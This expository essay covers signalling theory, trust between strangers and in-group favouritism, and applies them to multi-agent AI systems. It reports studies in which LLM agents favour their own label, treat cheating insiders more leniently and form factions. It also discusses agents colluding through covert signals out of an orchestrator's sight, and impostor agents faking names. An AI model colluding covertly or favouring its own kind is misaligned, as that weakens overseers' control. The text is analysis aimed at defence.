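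Children pay attention to accent very early. In *The Native Language of Social Cognition* (2007), Katherine Kinzler, Emmanuel Dupoux and Elizabeth Spelke found that babies of five or six months looked longer at someone who had spoken with a native accent than at someone with a foreign one. Ten-month-olds preferred to take toys from a speaker of their own language, and five-year-olds preferred native speakers as friends. In a later study, *Accent Trumps Race in Guiding Children's Social Preferences* (2009), white American five-year-olds chose white children as friends from silent photographs alone. When they could also hear the children speak, they preferred a Black child with a native accent to a white child with a foreign one.

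Adults also seem to treat accent differently from race. In 2014, David Pietraszewski and Alex Schwartz used the memory confusion method and found that people sorted speakers by accent. They did so about as strongly when the speakers also belonged to alliances that cut across accent, whereas sorting by race fell in the similar experiments described earlier. Accent therefore seems to mean something to people beyond who is allied with whom.

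That fits the theory that accent indicates shared norms but doesn't establish it. The children may have expected a native speaker to be kinder or easier to talk to, or they may just have liked what was familiar. To separate these explanations, researchers could give children one game that depends on knowing local rules and another that depends only on generosity. If accent is mainly a marker of norms, it should affect their choices much more in the first game.

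### When AI agents would follow these dynamics

These models could apply to AI agents, but only in populations that meet several conditions. One condition is that the process that copies successful agents must copy their markers along with their behavior. Riolo and colleagues point out that their simulation also describes learning, in which an agent adopts the tag and tolerance of another agent that scores higher. The firm imagined earlier, which keeps the agents that earn the most, would do much the same if it replaced the rest with exact copies of those agents. If it copied only their instructions and gave every copy a new name, the names would no longer predict behavior.

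Agents also get no advantage from a marker that attracts help if the firm judges them by customers' ratings and they rarely deal with other agents.

The simulations by Riolo and colleagues settled into their usual pattern within a few hundred generations. A developer that replaced its model four times a year would take 75 years to get through 300 generations, while an automated system that revised its agents' prompts every hour would take less than two weeks. These dynamics are therefore more likely to appear among prompts than among successive models.

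Copies of one model are like a clone, and Hamilton expected the members of a clone to show the highest degree of mutual altruism because they share every gene. Two copies of a model would probably behave alike if they had the same instructions, so a shared model name can be a useful marker. But operators can give the copies opposite instructions without changing the name, and a displayed name is easy to falsify. Agents that help whoever shows the right name are therefore as exposed to mimics as the marked cooperators in the donation game.

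A designer could instead imitate FLO1 and make the marker part of the help. For instance, coding agents could share a store of test results that an agent can read only after adding its own results, which the system checks by rerunning the tests. An agent with a false name would still have to contribute to use the store, and if it did, it would be a good partner whatever its name.

How easily mimics can exploit helpers also depends on which agents meet. If new copies mostly work alongside the agents they came from, as they might within one company's project, helpers benefit one another and mimics mostly meet other mimics. An open market, where any agent can hire any other, lacks this protection. More encounters may help a marked group get started, as they did when Riolo and colleagues raised the number of chances to help from two to three, but they also give a mimic more agents to exploit.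 McAvity and colleagues' result suggests that the surviving agents could end up favouring their own even if they didn't know which model they ran on and their learned rules simply listed which names to help.

Markers of shared rules should work better than markers of goodwill among AI agents, for the same reason as among people. An agent has little to gain by falsely claiming to follow a particular data format, because its partner will find out when it can't open the first file. An orchestrator could reasonably use such a marker to decide which subagents can work together, but it would still need other evidence before letting any of them delete files.

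## Judging how hard a signal is to fake

To judge a stranger's goodwill, an agent needs a signal that is worth sending for cooperators but not for mimics. An honest agent must lose less by sending it than it gains from being trusted, while a mimic must lose more than it would gain.

### The price of a false signal

Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to anyone. An honest agent must give up 3 to send the signal, and a mimic must give up 12 to copy it. Then someone finds a way to copy it by giving up only 1.

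| | Honest agent | Mimic, copying is hard | Mimic, copying is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of being trusted | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of the signal | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Gain from signalling | 7 | −2 | 9 |

When a signal is hard to copy, only honest agents send it, so receivers can trust everyone who does. Once copying becomes easy, everyone sends the signal, so receivers learn nothing from it and have to rely on the share of honest agents in the population. If that share is below their threshold for trust, they stop responding to the signal, and honest agents have no reason to keep sending it.

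Whether a signal deters a mimic depends on the benefit of faking it as well as the cost. A cost of 12 deters a mimic that could steal 10 but not one that could steal 15, so a signal that works for small favours may fail for large ones. Reusing a copy also lowers the cost of each deception, so a copy that costs 12 to make and fools two victims costs only 6 per victim.

The cost of faking a signal can also be a risk of punishment. If a badge costs 1 and a mimic has a 50% chance of being fined 22, the mimic's expected cost is 12, while an honest agent pays only 1.

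### Whether honest signals have to be wasteful

Penn and Számadó (2019) argue in *The Handicap Principle* that biologists were wrong in their long-held belief that an honest signal must harm the animal that gives it. The paper traces how this idea, called the handicap principle, became the leading explanation of honest signals. The zoologist Amotz Zahavi proposed it in 1975 to explain ornaments like the peacock's tail. He argued that the tail's function is to make survival harder, because only a male of high genetic quality can survive with such a burden.

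John Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game seemed to support Zahavi. As *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* describes it, a child can signal need, and complete honesty is stable only if the child loses a fair amount by signalling. In a simplified version, food is worth 10 to a starving chick and 4 to a well-fed one, and either chick loses 5 by begging. Begging gives the starving chick a net gain of 5 and the well-fed chick a net loss of 1, so only the starving chick begs. The honest chick has to lose something because begging takes the same amount from both chicks and only the benefit of food differs.

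In 1990 Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that biologists took as proof of the handicap principle. In the model, a stronger signal harms a low-quality male more than it harms a high-quality one. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) argues that this does not prove the principle, because honest males in the model signal despite the harm and waste nothing.

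Számadó and colleagues then worked out every pattern of costs that keeps a signaller honest in models of this type. A chick that can ask its parent for any amount of food, z, shows how their result works. Each unit of food is worth 2 to the chick, and the parent does best by giving 4 units. The chick will ask for exactly 4 if begging changes its fitness by

T(z) = D − 2(z − 4) − (z − 4)².

D is what begging does to the fitness of a chick that asks honestly. Adding the value of the food, 2z, gives a total of D + 8 − (z − 4)², which is highest at z = 4 whatever D is:

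| Food the chick asks for | Honest begging costs 3 (D = −3) | Honest begging is free (D = 0) | Honest begging benefits the chick by 1 (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 7 | 8 |

A chick that asks for a fifth unit gains food worth 2 but loses 3 through the extra begging. This keeps chicks honest in all three columns, including the one where honest begging benefits them.

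People in the laboratory seem to respond the same way. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) varied the cost of an honest signal separately from the trade-off facing a dishonest signaller. The trade-off had a much larger effect on how honestly participants communicated.

Anyone choosing a partner should ask how hard it would have been for a mimic to produce the same signal. A partner that put a lot of resources into its signal may simply have had plenty of them.

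### How taxi drivers read strangers

The theory assumes that people know roughly what a signal costs honest agents and mimics, and what each stands to gain. In 2001, Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta applied it to how people decide whom to trust. Observers can't see honesty directly, so they infer it from signs such as a steady look, an accent or a club tie. A dishonest person who knows which signs observers look for can display them, which Bacharach and Gambetta call the secondary problem of trust.

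The problem of confirming identity arises even with old partners. The London banker in Coleman's example, who lent £200,000 after a phone call, knew that the shipowner could be relied on to repay, but he also had to know that the voice on the line was the shipowner's. Coleman mentions that a trainee asked about this but doesn't pursue the question himself.

In *Streetwise*, Gambetta and Hamill tested the account on taxi drivers in Belfast and New York, who had to decide within seconds whether to let a stranger sit behind them. Robbers in New York and sectarian gunmen in Belfast posed as ordinary customers. At least 250 New York drivers of livery cabs, which passengers usually book by phone, were murdered between 1990 and May 2002. In Belfast, 17 taxi drivers had been killed since 1972, most of them Catholics.

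Gambetta and Hamill expected drivers to rely on signs that real passengers show at little cost and attackers can't easily copy. That is roughly what they found:

| What the driver notices | How easily an attacker could show it | How drivers treated it |
|---|---|---|
| A smile, a business suit or a skullcap | Easily | Not reassuring by itself |
| A pickup at a business address or a synagogue | With some trouble, since the attacker has to be there | Reassuring together with other signs |
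| A middle-aged woman | Hardly at all, unless the attacker is one or sends one | Reassuring together with other signs |

A skullcap was therefore weak evidence on a street corner, but stronger evidence on a man leaving a synagogue. Combining signs makes an attacker harder to mistake for a genuine passenger. Suppose 90% of genuine passengers show a certain sign, 10% of attackers manage to copy it, and one hailer in five is an attacker. Among people with the sign, 97.3% are genuine. If a second sign is equally common among genuine passengers and equally hard to copy, 99.7% of people with both are genuine. The second sign adds this much only if copying the first doesn't make it easier to copy, just as buying a suit doesn't help a robber come out of a locked office.

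The evidence a driver needs also depends on how dangerous the area is. If only one hailer in a hundred were an attacker, 99.9% of those with a single sign would be genuine, so a driver could rely on much weaker evidence.

Drivers who were still unsure asked questions that an impostor would struggle to answer, so a passenger's first signals only had to persuade the driver to stop. Even that was hard for some honest passengers. The Black writer Lawrence Otis Graham waved a copy of the *Wall Street Journal* to get New York taxis to stop for him. A robber could do the same, since anyone can buy a newspaper, but Graham used this easily faked signal to get close enough to give the driver a better one.

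Drivers also held false beliefs. Many people in Northern Ireland thought they could recognise Catholics by close-set eyes. Gambetta and Hamill expected mistaken suspicions to last longest, because drivers rarely learn that a refusal was wrong.

The evidence comes from interviews with 45 drivers in Belfast and 63 in New York. Only 32 of the 45 interviews with Hispanic drivers in New York were good enough to use, partly because some drivers spoke little English or distrusted the researchers. Most of what Gambetta and Hamill know about attackers comes from drivers and newspapers. Drivers may also describe their decisions as more careful than they were, and those killed after misjudging a passenger could not be interviewed.

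### Whether people can recognise a cooperator

Taxi drivers can use the address, the time of night and the street to judge a passenger. It is much less clear whether people can spot a cooperator from a face or a conversation. The economist Robert Frank argued that they can, because emotions such as sympathy and guilt make people generous and also show in ways that are hard to fake.

Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested this in 1993 with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The 99 participants talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that they would then play the game. They could make promises but couldn't enforce them. Each then predicted what the other two would do, which gave 198 predictions. About 76% were right, compared with the 65% expected from someone who predicted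 cooperation at random but as often as the participants did.

That result is real but modest. About 74% of the decisions were to cooperate, so someone who predicted cooperation every time would have done nearly as well.

*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reports three new, similar studies and combines them with the original and two others. It gives the results as odds ratios, where 1 means predictions were no better than chance and 2 means the odds of predicting cooperation were twice as high for a real cooperator as for a defector.

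| Study | Participants | Time to talk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig, 2002 | 143 | 10 minutes | 2.58 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 25 minutes | 0.90 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 30 minutes | 2.19 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes | 4.00 |
| All six studies combined | | | 2.19 |

Study 1 failed to replicate the original finding. Sparks and colleagues tentatively suggest that its participants may have learned less about each other because its groups were the largest. The six results also differ by more than chance would explain, so the combined figure is a rough average of rather different experiments.

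An odds ratio of 2.19 is less useful than it sounds. Suppose 70% of players cooperate, and an observer wrongly predicts cooperation for 60% of the defectors. With this odds ratio, the players predicted to cooperate will do so 75% of the time, and the rest will cooperate 58% of the time. The prediction should change the observer's decision only if the threshold for trust is between those two figures. The observer should trust everybody if the threshold is 1/3, and nobody if it is 98%.

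Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, had 105 students chat in groups of three for ten minutes and told them about the game only afterwards. The students then played it and guessed what the others had done. Other students guessed from videos of the conversations.

| Who guessed | Correct guesses | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
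| The player affected by the decision | 109 of 206 | 108.1 |
| The third person in the conversation | 112 of 206 | 116.5 |
| Video viewers who didn't know a game was coming | 228 of 409 | 210.4 |
| Video viewers who knew | 213 of 411 | 206.6 |

Only the viewers who didn't know about the game came close to beating chance (p = 0.06). Their success came entirely from guesses about the opposite sex, a pattern that Manson and colleagues hadn't predicted. The players guessed right 109 times, but would have been right 136 times if they had always guessed cooperation. They seem to have relied on their own choices, since 87% of their guesses about how a partner had treated them matched how they had treated that partner. An earlier experiment had linked crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face to selfish play, but these gestures didn't predict it in this experiment.

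The results of the two kinds of experiment may be compatible. People who know that a game is coming can decide to cheat and then have to hide it, so their partners can look for signs of that intention and judge any promises they make. People making small talk without expecting a game haven't decided anything yet. If this is right, people can sometimes detect a plan to cheat but are much worse at detecting a general tendency to cheat.

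Photographs seem to help even less. In one experiment, 131 students decided whether to trust people they had seen only in photographs, with money at stake. In another, 266 students predicted how trustworthy such people had been. Neither the decisions nor the predictions matched how the people had behaved. Short videos have given mixed results. Sylwester and colleagues found in 2012 that viewers did better than chance with clips of one to five seconds but not with clips of one to two minutes, the opposite of what we would expect if more evidence helped.

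Slepian and Ames (2016) found that judgements from faces were accurate, and argue that this is because people learn what others expect from their looks and come to act accordingly. If so, the face predicts behaviour because observers have been treating it as a signal, not because it reveals character.

Cheats also have a reason to make themselves attractive partners. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports an experiment in which players could choose whom to play with. They more often turned down people who intended to cooperate than people who intended to defect. This might be because defectors, who stand to gain most from being chosen, put more effort into persuasion.

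Some psychologists have used Wason's four-card task to look for an ability to detect altruists. Brown and Moore (2000), in *Is prospective altruist-detection an evolved solution to the adaptive problem*, changed the story so that the right cards were the ones that could identify an altruist, and they report supportive evidence. Sperber and Girotto's objection to the cheater experiments applies here too, since people may simply be good at finding members of any category they are told to look for. Also, because the information on the cards is true, the experiment can show that people know what an altruist would do, but not that they can manage the harder task of telling a real altruist from someone acting like one.

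A 2006 meta-analysis by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, covering 24,483 judges, found that people correctly classified 54% of statements as truths or lies, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. At these rates, if one statement in ten is a lie, a listener who relies on demeanour alone will be right in only about 12% of accusations. Many of the experiments used lies that mattered little to the liar, and serious lies may be easier to detect.

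Manson and colleagues also raise a theoretical objection to Frank. Even if sincere sympathy shows on the face in a way that defectors find hard to copy, any mutation that let a defector copy it easily would spread, just as a new way of copying a badge would. A signal that is hard to fake now may therefore become easier to fake.

### Disguise in animals

Biologists distinguish two main uses of mimicry. In defensive mimicry, a harmless animal resembles a dangerous or foul-tasting one, so predators leave it alone. In aggressive mimicry, a predator or parasite resembles something its victim wants to approach.

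Harmless kingsnakes in the south-eastern United States have coloured rings like those of venomous coral snakes. David Pfennig and colleagues put out plasticine snakes with and without rings, and reported in 2001 that predators avoided the ringed ones only in places where coral snakes live. The disguise depends on coral snakes living nearby. It also depends on the risk of checking, because a predator can find out whether a ringed snake is harmless only by attacking it.

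Aggressive mimics are closer to the cheats discussed here, since they need their victims to trust them. The bluestreak cleaner wrasse eats parasites off larger fish, which hold still and let it work. A blenny with the same colours and shape can get just as close, and sometimes bites a piece out of the larger fish's fin. In the 1960s, James Lloyd discovered that female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the flashes that females of other species use to answer males, then eat the males that come.

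A male firefly could protect himself by approaching fewer lights, but he would also find fewer mates. As long as most answers are genuine, he can benefit from taking the risk, even though a mistake kills him. A receiver may therefore keep responding to a signal that it could recognize as unreliable if close inspection were easier. For an orchestrator, easier checks would reduce mimicry even if false names were no harder to make.

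### Signals that outsiders miss

A covert signal reveals what an agent is to some observers but not others, whereas a disguise hides it from everyone. If someone makes a joke that depends on knowing an obscure film, they learn who else has seen it, and the rest of the room hardly notices. Politicians do something similar with phrases that sound ordinary to most voters but mean more to a few.

Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath (2018), in *Evolution of Cooperation via Covert Signaling*, worked out when this beats saying openly who you are. Everyone in their model cooperates, so there are no cheats to avoid, but people work better with others like themselves. An open signal reaches each person with probability r. Similar people who receive it come to like the sender, and dissimilar people come to dislike them. Only similar people ever understand a covert signal, and they catch it less often, with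 probability γr. A person who asks for help gets one of these payoffs:

| The partner... | Payoff |
|---|---|
| dislikes the person | 0 |
| is dissimilar and neutral | 1 |
| is similar and neutral | 1 + α |
| is similar and likes the person | 1 + α + β |

If people have to work with whoever happens to be there, the comparison is simple. Let s be the chance that two people are similar. An open signaller meets someone who dislikes them with probability r(1 − s), and each time loses 1. A covert signaller misses being liked with an extra probability of sr(1 − γ), and each time loses β. Covert signals are better when

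(1 − s)/s > β(1 − γ).

If β = 2 and covert signals get through half as often as open ones, the right side is 1. When only one person in five is similar, the left side is 4, well above 1, so covert signals work better. When four in five are similar, the left side is 0.25, so open signals work better. Covert signals can therefore be the better choice even though they get through half as often, provided that most people are different.

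The comparison changes when people can sometimes choose among several partners. The table uses the model's payoff formulas with s = 0.5, r = γ = 0.7 and α = β = 1:

| Partners to choose from | Covert signals win if the share of forced choices exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 30 | 0.1% |

Open signals help a person find a partner who likes them when there are only a few candidates. With thirty candidates, even a covert signaller nearly always finds one, so open and covert signallers differ only in how many enemies they have made when the choice is forced. Open signals also do better when messages of every kind often fail to arrive, because information is then scarce.

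The model assumes that outsiders never decode a covert signal and that nobody has a reason to fake one, but both possibilities matter for trust. Smaldino and colleagues note that if outsiders sometimes decode these signals, saying nothing may become the best strategy. A joke that depends on years of shared experience may be hard for an impostor to make, but a code word, like the secret handshake described earlier, is easy to repeat once it leaks.

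AI agents could use covert signals without meaning any harm. Subagents that share a model might recognise one another's phrasing and work together more smoothly, without an orchestrator from another developer noticing. Bad agents could use the same signals to form an alliance undetected, so an orchestrator has a reason to look for agents that cooperate unusually well with some partners after exchanging messages that look ordinary.

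### What an AI agent can show a stranger

A subagent that wants work can state its values, give its name, write in a recognisable style or point to past work. The table ranks these signals by how hard they would probably be for an impostor to fake, starting with the easiest. The ranking is inferred from what faking each signal would take, and could differ in a particular system.

| What the agent shows | What an impostor has to do | What the orchestrator learns if it is genuine |
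|---|---|---|
| Stated values | Write a few sentences | What the agent says it aims to do |
| Name | Change a text field, or get a false entry onto a list | Which model or operator is involved |
| Writing style | Imitate samples, or run the same model with hostile instructions | Which model probably wrote the text |
| Past work | Do comparable work, or take over someone else's record | What the agent can do and how it has behaved so far |

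Stated values are the least useful signal because any language model can write a promise that sounds as sincere as an honest agent's. They are still useful when an agent promises something specific, such as never deleting a file without asking, because the orchestrator can later check whether the agent kept its promise.

A false name takes slightly more effort if somebody other than the agent controls the list. Where agents introduce themselves, a name costs no more than a promise. (A cryptographic credential can raise the price of a false name, but it leaves open what the agent behind the name has been told to do.)

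An impostor that pays for access to the same model as the agent it imitates gets all of that model's writing habits at once, just as a robber who is a middle-aged woman needs no disguise to look like one. Style seems harder to fake for an impostor that runs a different model, because it involves many small habits, and the taxi drivers' experience suggests that clusters of signs are worth more than single ones. But the impostor can reuse the imitation on thousands of orchestrators, so each deception may take almost no work.

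Past work is the hardest signal to fake, at least for an agent that lacks the skill. A skilled cheat can build a good record at the same cost as an honest agent, but the record still separates them if the honest agent can use it for longer. Suppose a record costs 12 to build and each job earns 10, whether the agent does it honestly or steals. An honest agent that uses the record for ten jobs earns 100 − 12 = 88. A cheat whose first theft destroys the record earns 10 − 12 = −2.

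This works only if other orchestrators hear about the theft and the cheat can't move to a clean record. It also fails if cheating on one job would gain much more than cheating on the others. A cheat could put 12 into building a record by doing small jobs honestly for months, then steal 100. An orchestrator should therefore compare the record with the job it is about to assign, and limit the subagent's permissions so that the most it could gain by cheating is less than what it would take to build such a record again.

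## Measuring whether AI agents favour their own group

An orchestrator that favours subagents with its own label is easy to exploit with a false label, and it may pass over better partners even when every label is true. Researchers have tested AI agents for this bias with an experiment that the psychologist Henri Tajfel designed for people. The results depend heavily on whether the agent loses anything by being generous and on what it has seen other agents do.

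### Groups that mean nothing

In 1970 Tajfel described experiments with teenage boys from a school near Bristol. In one, the boys looked at paintings by Klee and Kandinsky and said which they preferred. The experimenters then told each boy that he was in the group that preferred one painter or the other, but they had assigned the groups at random. Such groups are called minimal groups, because an arbitrary label defines them and their members share no history or interest.

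Each boy then sat alone and divided points, worth a little money, between two other boys. He knew only their code numbers and groups, and he couldn't give anything to himself. One set of options, shortened here, looked like this:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boy from his own group | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Boy from the other group | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |

A boy who wanted the most points for his own group would choose the last option. Many leaned towards the first, giving up points for their own group to stay ahead of the other.

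The boys may have used the group label partly to guess who would return a favour, since each boy's earnings depended on what the others gave him. In 1993 Karp, Yamagishi and colleagues gave some participants a fixed payment that nobody else could affect, and the favouritism disappeared. In terms of the donation game, people seem to expect a higher p from members of their own group, even when the group is a few minutes old.

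### Agents in place of schoolboys

Wang, Gu and colleagues (*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, 2026) ran a close copy of the experiment with 64 GPT-4o mini agents. The prompt told each agent that it was a boarding-school student in Group A or Group B, and gave it a name, interests and personality traits. The agent then chose one of 13 columns, each awarding points to two other students. In one version, column 1 gave 18 points to the first student and 6 to the second, column 7 gave 12 to each, and column 13 gave 7 and 18. If only one of the students belonged to the agent's own group, that student came first, so a lower-numbered column meant more favouritism.

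The researchers also varied how much the outsider lost when the agent favoured the insider. The table shows the average column the agents chose.

| Outsider's loss for each point the insider gains | Both students from one group | Insider and outsider, all agents | Insider and outsider, outsider human |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 6.72–6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| 1 point | 6.84–6.88 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
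| About half a point | 6.47–6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

An average of about 4 in the middle row corresponds to 15 points for the insider and 9 for the outsider. In the bottom row, one agent picked the column that gave 19 points to a fellow member of Group A and took 14 from a student in Group B. Its stated reason was to support its classmate. Column 7 would have taken 2 points from each student.

When the agents read that everyone in the other group was human, the favouritism disappeared. Wang and colleagues think that models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, which restrains the bias only while the models believe they are dealing with people. An attacker who manipulates that belief can bring the bias back. They also report that the bias persists when an agent is uncertain whether the others are human, but they tested only doubts that they had planted themselves. We still don't know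 how agents treat a person who gives them an ordinary reason for doubt, such as an odd username.

The paper's agents favoured one group of agents over another. Despite its title, they favoured AI over people only when someone had tampered with their beliefs. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* also gives little support to the idea that machines are generally loyal to one another. It tested eight LLMs by asking how much they trusted human experts and algorithms, and by showing them examples of how well each had performed. It found no consistent preference.

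### When giving costs something

Neither Tajfel's boys nor these agents lost anything by their choices. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether that matters. Chen placed eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent split ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. A log of about thirty events showed the agent what it had given, what it had received and from whom, and which group everyone was in. The agent then made a series of decisions about how to treat two candidates, with no memory of its previous answers.

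Favouritism here means the points given to the candidate from the agent's own group minus the points given to the other, so a 7–3 split scores 4. By comparing decisions that differed in a single respect, Chen measured two effects:

- The label effect is the rise in favouritism when an agent that has no log can see the candidates' groups.
- The history effect is the further rise when the agent also has the log.

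In the free version of the task, the agent had to give away all ten points, and the prompt told it that it would receive nothing either way. In the costly version, it could keep as many as it liked. Chen ran both versions on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models, and the whole project used about 4,400 of these small societies. These are the results for ten of the models:

| Model | History effect, free → costly | Label effect, free → costly |
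|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | −1.26 → 0.01 | 1.55 → 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.42 → 3.77 | 6.23 → 1.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.22 → 4.76 | 4.86 → 1.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 → 5.57 | 9.24 → 4.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.43 → 7.75 | 9.57 → 2.25 |
| o3 | 5.29 → 7.21 | 4.46 → 1.27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 → 0.07 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 → 4.45 | 3.62 → 2.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.06 → 0.08 | 0.00 → 0.42 |
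| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 → 0.07 | 0.00 → −0.08 |

On GPT-4.1 mini, the label effect fell from 6.23 points to 1.84 when giving was costly, while the history effect rose from 0.42 to 3.77. Both effects changed in the same directions on most other models. When giving was free, the label effect was often so large that history had almost no room to add to it. On GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, it was 9.57 points out of a possible 10.

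In more than half of the decisions that Chen examined in the free version, the agent gave all ten points to one candidate. Deleting the statement that the agent would receive nothing cut such decisions to a quarter, and letting the agent keep points eliminated them.

Measuring favouritism in points somewhat exaggerates the effect of history, though the effect remains when favouritism is measured as a share of the points given away. An agent that keeps 4 of its 10 points has only 6 to give, so its favouritism can't exceed 6. Agents also became more generous once they had a history, so they had more points to divide unequally. GPT-4.1 mini kept about 4 points without a history, so a label effect of 1.84 means that its own group got about 65% of what it gave away. With a history, favouritism rises to about 5.6, and the group's share must be at least 78%.

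Longer histories had more influence. The effect peaked after two rounds in GPT-5.6 Terra, but GPT-4.1 was still becoming more partial after ten. GPT-4.1 mini's history effect also extended to two newcomers with a group label and no record. It was 3.49 points towards them, almost as large as towards agents it knew. A stranger with the right label thus benefits from the good conduct of others who have it, and a mimic could exploit this by copying the label.

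The wording of the prompt also changed the results. Chen tested versions in plain prose, in a compressed format, and with "team" in place of "group". The plain-prose version reduced GPT-4.1 mini's history effect from 3.77 to −0.10 and GPT-4o's from 2.45 to 0.58. Using "team" raised the label effect in the free task to its maximum on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Only the nine stronger OpenAI models kept a history effect above 2 points under every wording, so the figures for GPT-4.1 mini illustrate the pattern well but are among the least robust.

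### Names, scripts and records

Many agents still favoured their own group after Chen hid the labels, either out of lasting loyalty to the group or because they recognised individuals from the log. To find out which, Chen gave the candidates new names and left the log unchanged. Favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models and from 6.58 to 0.11 on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the agents had been recognising individuals. When the labels were visible, new names made hardly any difference on most models, because the agents could use the labels.

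Chen then replaced the real history with six scripted ones. The table shows favouritism in the costly task with labels hidden.

| What the log shows | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group favours itself | 5.97 | 8.96 | 5.61 | 0.83 |
| Everyone splits evenly | 1.15 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| The agent's own group favours the other group | −5.04 | −9.01 | −6.72 | −3.23 |
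| Each group favours itself, but this insider was stingy to the agent and this outsider generous | 4.31 | −8.85 | −7.51 | −4.02 |
| Only the agent's own past choices, favouring its group | 5.07 | 6.33 | 0.23 | −0.28 |
| Only other agents' choices, each favouring its own group | 4.21 | 8.43 | 4.96 | 0.65 |

All eighteen models favoured the other group after watching their own group do so. This is hard to explain if the models have a fixed loyalty to their own group.

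In the fourth script, an individual's record conflicts with the group's. Eleven of the OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest favoured the stingy insider. A good record can therefore outweigh membership, much as people in the memory experiments relied less on race once they saw who was allied with whom. But showing the labels shifted some mid-sized models towards the insider. GPT-4.1 went from favouring the outsider by 1.6 points to favouring the insider by 0.5. Showing labels to an orchestrator that runs on such a model might make it choose a worse partner.

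GPT-6 Astra's results show why an audit should include scripted histories. In ordinary play it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, so it appeared impartial. But after a scripted history in which groups favoured themselves, it favoured its own group by 5.61 points. Ordinary play had not revealed this because the model always opened with an even split and so encountered only even splits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly, favouring its own group by 5.74 points under the same script. Either model might become partial in a mixed population where other agents take sides. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism towards its own group.

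When the log showed one member of the agent's own group cheating, almost every model gave that member nothing, but most treated the other members as before. Some OpenAI models were more lenient towards an insider who cheated than towards an outsider who did the same, by 1 to 4.3 points. An orchestrator with this bias would give a bad subagent more chances if the two shared a label.

### Factions in mixed groups of models

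Chen's agents divided points between two candidates at a time. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) studies how labels affect a whole team. Teams of 9, 12 or 25 agents, drawn from up to five open-weight model families such as Qwen and Gemma, play two games. In Leader Election, the agents win if at least three quarters of them vote for the same leader. In Exclusion, they vote to remove one another until only a few remain, and each removal needs about two thirds of the votes. The agents all share the same goal, and none gains if its own family does well.

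In each round, an agent votes and sends a message to two others of its choice. The researchers changed only the labels that agents could see:

- Some agents saw everyone's true model family, including their own.
- Others saw false families, because the researchers had shuffled the labels.
- A third set saw colours, such as teal and coral, which carry no reputation.
- The rest saw no labels.

Del Giudice and colleagues measured factions by how often an agent's vote matched the vote of an agent that had just written to it. If Ash writes to Birch in five rounds and Birch's vote matches Ash's in the round after three of them, the link from Ash to Birch is 0.6. They divided the average link between agents with the same label by the average link between agents with different labels, counting pairs that never made contact as zero. In Leader Election with nine agents, three from each family, this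 ratio was 2.46 when the true labels were visible.

A high ratio shows that agents agree more with their own kind, but the team might still not have split into camps. The researchers therefore used a standard algorithm to find clusters of agents that often agreed, without telling it the labels. They then scored how well the clusters matched the labels, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. They counted an experiment as factional only if both measures passed all their statistical tests. These are the match scores for teams of twelve with equal numbers from each family:

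| Labels the agents saw | What the clusters are compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| True families | True families | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Shuffled families | Labels shown | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Shuffled families | True families | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Shuffled colours | Labels shown | 0.21 | 0.75 |

Factions formed in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled model-family labels, and in none of the 12 without labels. Each experiment had 50 runs. Colour labels also produced factions every time, so the agents weren't just reacting to what they knew about Qwen or Gemma.

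When asked which family they belonged to after reading a false label, models repeated the label in 78% of answers and gave their true family in only 11%. One agent that ran on Qwen but was labelled "Gpt" told another that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence". Unlike Hamilton's clones, these agents sided with whoever had the same label, regardless of the underlying model.

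Factions made the teams slower and less successful. The table compares teams of twelve that saw no labels with teams of twelve that saw true labels. It includes a third task, in which agents elected a leader to answer a hard science question for the group.

| Task | Success | Rounds | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114,000 → 208,000 |
| Exclusion | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219,000 → 295,000 |
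| Science questions | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395,000 → 430,000 |

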